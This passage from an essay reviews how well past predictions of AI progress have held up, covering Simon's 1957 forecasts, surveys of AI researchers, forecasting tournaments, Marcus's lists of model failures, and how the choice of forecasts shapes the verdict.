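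The remedy is a list that includes the failures, such as Christensen's database, which covers every drive on the market, including those of the 109 newcomers that went out of business. He classed four smaller sizes as disruptive. The 8-inch, 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives replaced larger ones, but the 1.8-inch did not. Hewlett-Packard also released a 1.3-inch drive in 1992 and withdrew it about two years later. Counting that one, three out of five became good enough for the main market, though all five were sizes of a single product whose capacity grew unusually fast.

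## How forecasts based on current abilities turned out

AI researchers have made forecasts with deadlines since the 1950s, so we can check whether they mostly expected too much or too little. The best-known early ones come from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on AI. In a 1957 lecture, published in a journal the next year, they predicted that four things would happen within ten years.

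Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints the predictions and the evidence for them, a handful of programs. One could tell the letter O from the letter A, one proved theorems, one played a fair game of draughts, and a computer in Illinois composed music. Simon warned that such examples were "still very few", but thought the field was moving fast enough to justify the forecasts.

| Forecast for 1967 | Content | Date |
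|---|---|---|
| a computer is the world's chess champion | right in effect | 30 years late (1997) |
| a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | right | 29 to 59 years late |
| a computer writes music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | depends on the critics | unclear |
| most theories in psychology are computer programs or statements about them | wrong | |

When Simon's theorem forecast came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about 60 years. If that is too minor, the date is November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof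 is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Read strictly, Simon's phrase "discover and prove" would exclude this result, because Riemann had already proposed the hypothesis.

In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails, Simon calls his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and says he would make them again. That is fair only if the dates don't matter, since chess took 40 years instead of the ten he predicted.

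His next forecast was much broader. In *The shape of automation for men and management*, Simon (1965) expected machines to be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" (quoted in AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*). Machines couldn't do this by 1985 and still can't, since the best AI system fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Simon didn't expect people to run out of work, though. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, reads a 1960 essay by Simon as saying that people and machines would divide work according to their different strengths.

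### Surveys of AI researchers

Simon's forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so surveys, which include everyone's answers, are a better record. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would be able to do each task on a list, and Levermore (2023) checked the answers seven years later. By his count, the researchers had expected AI to be able to do nine of the tasks by then, and it could do ten.

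He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and the researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put them 1.5 times closer, so their forecasts weren't strongly skewed toward too early or too late. But someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, so the researchers were only slightly better than that at predicting which milestones AI would reach.

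Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The dates in this table are when the combined answers reach a 50% chance that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the forecasts in the last two columns should be close together, yet they are between 69 and 104 years apart, depending on the survey. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Researchers asked to name the year in which the chance for every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

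Forecast dates for individual tasks moved in both directions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, the dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks also included in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates than they did then. The team kept tasks on the list even if AI might already have done them, so some of the later dates may come from researchers who hadn't heard that AI had done the task.

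The researchers were much too cautious about mathematics in 2023. They expected AI to have at least an even chance at 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years, but they put six further off, including proving publishable theorems and solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) notes that the Riemann hypothesis is one of them. OpenAI had already released a solution to another, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026.

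### A gold medal at 2.3%

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts in AI, climate or other fields. Others were superforecasters, a name the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators gave to the most accurate 2% of forecasters in an earlier tournament on world politics. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the first 38 with known answers.

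In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The other rows show the odds that the two groups gave to the scores AI reached on three tests, which covered competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
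| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The four results are closely related, because the same better language models raised all four scores. It would be more accurate to say that the forecasters made one big mistake, about how fast language models would improve, than four separate ones. If the results were unrelated, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' odds and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

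The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about new technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

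### Forecasts for a single year

A survey by the website AI Digest asked for forecasts of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Measure | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
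| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted test scores far more accurately than those of 2022. They were looking only a year ahead, and some answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. They were also an unusual group, since most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better than people by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which is known for forecasting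 very rapid progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, each did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress.

### The expert panel and the fine print

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also regularly surveyed a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task, on METR's measure, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

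METR's later figure of 27 hours is for a 50% success rate on new tasks. If the slope of its original curve still applied, the figure for an 80% success rate would be about 5.4 hours, well beyond both medians. This is only a rough check, because the slope may be different on the new tasks.

Over nine months, the panel slightly raised its forecast of how important AI will be to society by 2040. Members rate this on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 members who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

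In late summer 2025 the panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median of about 20% for 2030 among both the 277 experts and the 58 superforecasters. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the Forecasting Research Institute, gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and Clay waits at least two years after publication.

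Under this rule, no solution from 2026 can qualify by 2027, so Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 will almost certainly look excellent even though AI helped to solve two of these problems in 2026. Even the answer for 2030 may depend on how quickly a journal publishes a 17-million-line proof. Mayland suggests that some of the panel's low figures may have reflected the same rule, so they are poor evidence of what the panel thought AI could do.

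### Lists of questions that models got wrong

Some sceptics make a different kind of prediction by publishing examples of what AI gets wrong. In 2020 Marcus posted questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 had answered incorrectly. One stated that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, and the model had to conclude that Peter loves Susan. Later that year he and Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. In one example, a thirsty person with a cold adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

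The individual failures didn't last. Alexander tried the GPT-3 questions on a newer version in 2022 and reported that it got most of them right. In 2025 a commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that the latest models handled all the GPT-2 examples and posted a correct answer about Peter and Susan.

Marcus replied in the same discussion that published examples are a poor test of general ability because developers can train on them. He said his main claim had been the broader one that "pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations [made-up statements] and reasoning". His objection is fair for the old questions, but GPT-6 Astra also got nearly all the newly written questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on a single attempt.

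Marcus's general claim is hard to judge. Models still make elementary mistakes, as he predicted, but he gave no error rate at which reasoning would count as solved. Developers also now add reinforcement learning and tools rather than relying on scaling alone, so a current model's success doesn't refute a claim about pure scaling. It does contradict the broader reading that language models would not get much better at reasoning.

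Marcus has also made a checkable bet. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, bet him that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film and mastering a new video game. Three others are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel, so Brundage can't win unless AI can do at least one of these.

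The bet is still open, with a year to run. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not meet the standard for a discovery, because the terms call for little or no human involvement and Alpöge worked with Claude. Wording also mattered when Brundage graded his own forecasts for 2017. He marked a 60% forecast of progress at the computer game StarCraft as false, but admitted that a plausible reading would have made it true.

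### A researcher who changed his mind

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies the security of AI systems, thought until about 2021 that language models had no practical use. He expected that a system trained to predict the next word would become incoherent after a few paragraphs and would never form an internal model of the world. He held this view through GPT-2, GPT-3 and a Google model that could explain jokes. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he says he was "clearly and obviously wrong".

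In March 2025, Carlini thought models might beat experts at most paid mental work within three to five years, but he also thought they might improve only in ordinary ways. He still believed that something would eventually stop the rapid growth, but had no idea what. He points out that someone watching the American space programme in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a base on the moon, but then the government cut the funding.

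Carlini advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down in advance exactly what a model would have to do to change their mind. The last barrier he could think of was producing new knowledge, though he found it hard to define. Twenty months later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Carlini joined Anthropic the week after he wrote the essay, so he is no longer a disinterested judge, but the mistakes he describes date from well before he joined.

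### Who picks the questions

Whether AI forecasts seem to expect too much or too little depends heavily on which ones someone collects. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September, it had settled five of the 11. Four were wrong because they predicted too much too soon, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth correctly predicted a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which forecasters in the 2022 tournament had considered very unlikely.

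Neither the well-known predictions nor the tournament questions are a random sample. People notice the well-known predictions because they are extreme, and tournament organisers prefer questions that a published score can settle, which are often about abilities that developers are working hard to improve.

If something forecast for 2030 happens early, the error is clear that day, but if it happens late, nobody can be sure of the error until 2030 is over. So in late 2026, a list of forecasts for 2030 can already include events that came sooner than expected but none that came later. Part of the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI comes from this delay in confirming the opposite error.

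In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* quoted two predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that by July 2026 the institute thought AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test. In another contest last summer, ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by a margin far too small to be significant, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Although four of the professionals ranked above every individual AI system, Cowen's prediction was clearly closer than Silver's.

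### Test scores and use in the world

Forecasts seem to err in different directions for tests with checkable answers and for use in the world. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 111 forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had clear outcomes. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

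The forecasts for driverless cars and radiology fit this pattern, since most gave dates that were too early. So does the 2025 survey's forecast of public concern, which was about three times too high. But the same survey's forecast of AI companies' revenue was too low by almost half, and revenue is surely a measure of use. Epoch AI found that forecasters had expected revenue to double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold.

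Mayland thinks technologies gain abilities quickly but come into use slowly. Driverless cars, for example, have to be built, and every city has its own rules. Allowing for such delays, he forecast in 2025 that driverless cars would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. The panel's experts forecast 7.3%, which would require the share to roughly triple every year. Waymo's rides have grown almost that fast since 2023, so the experts may turn out to be closer on this question.
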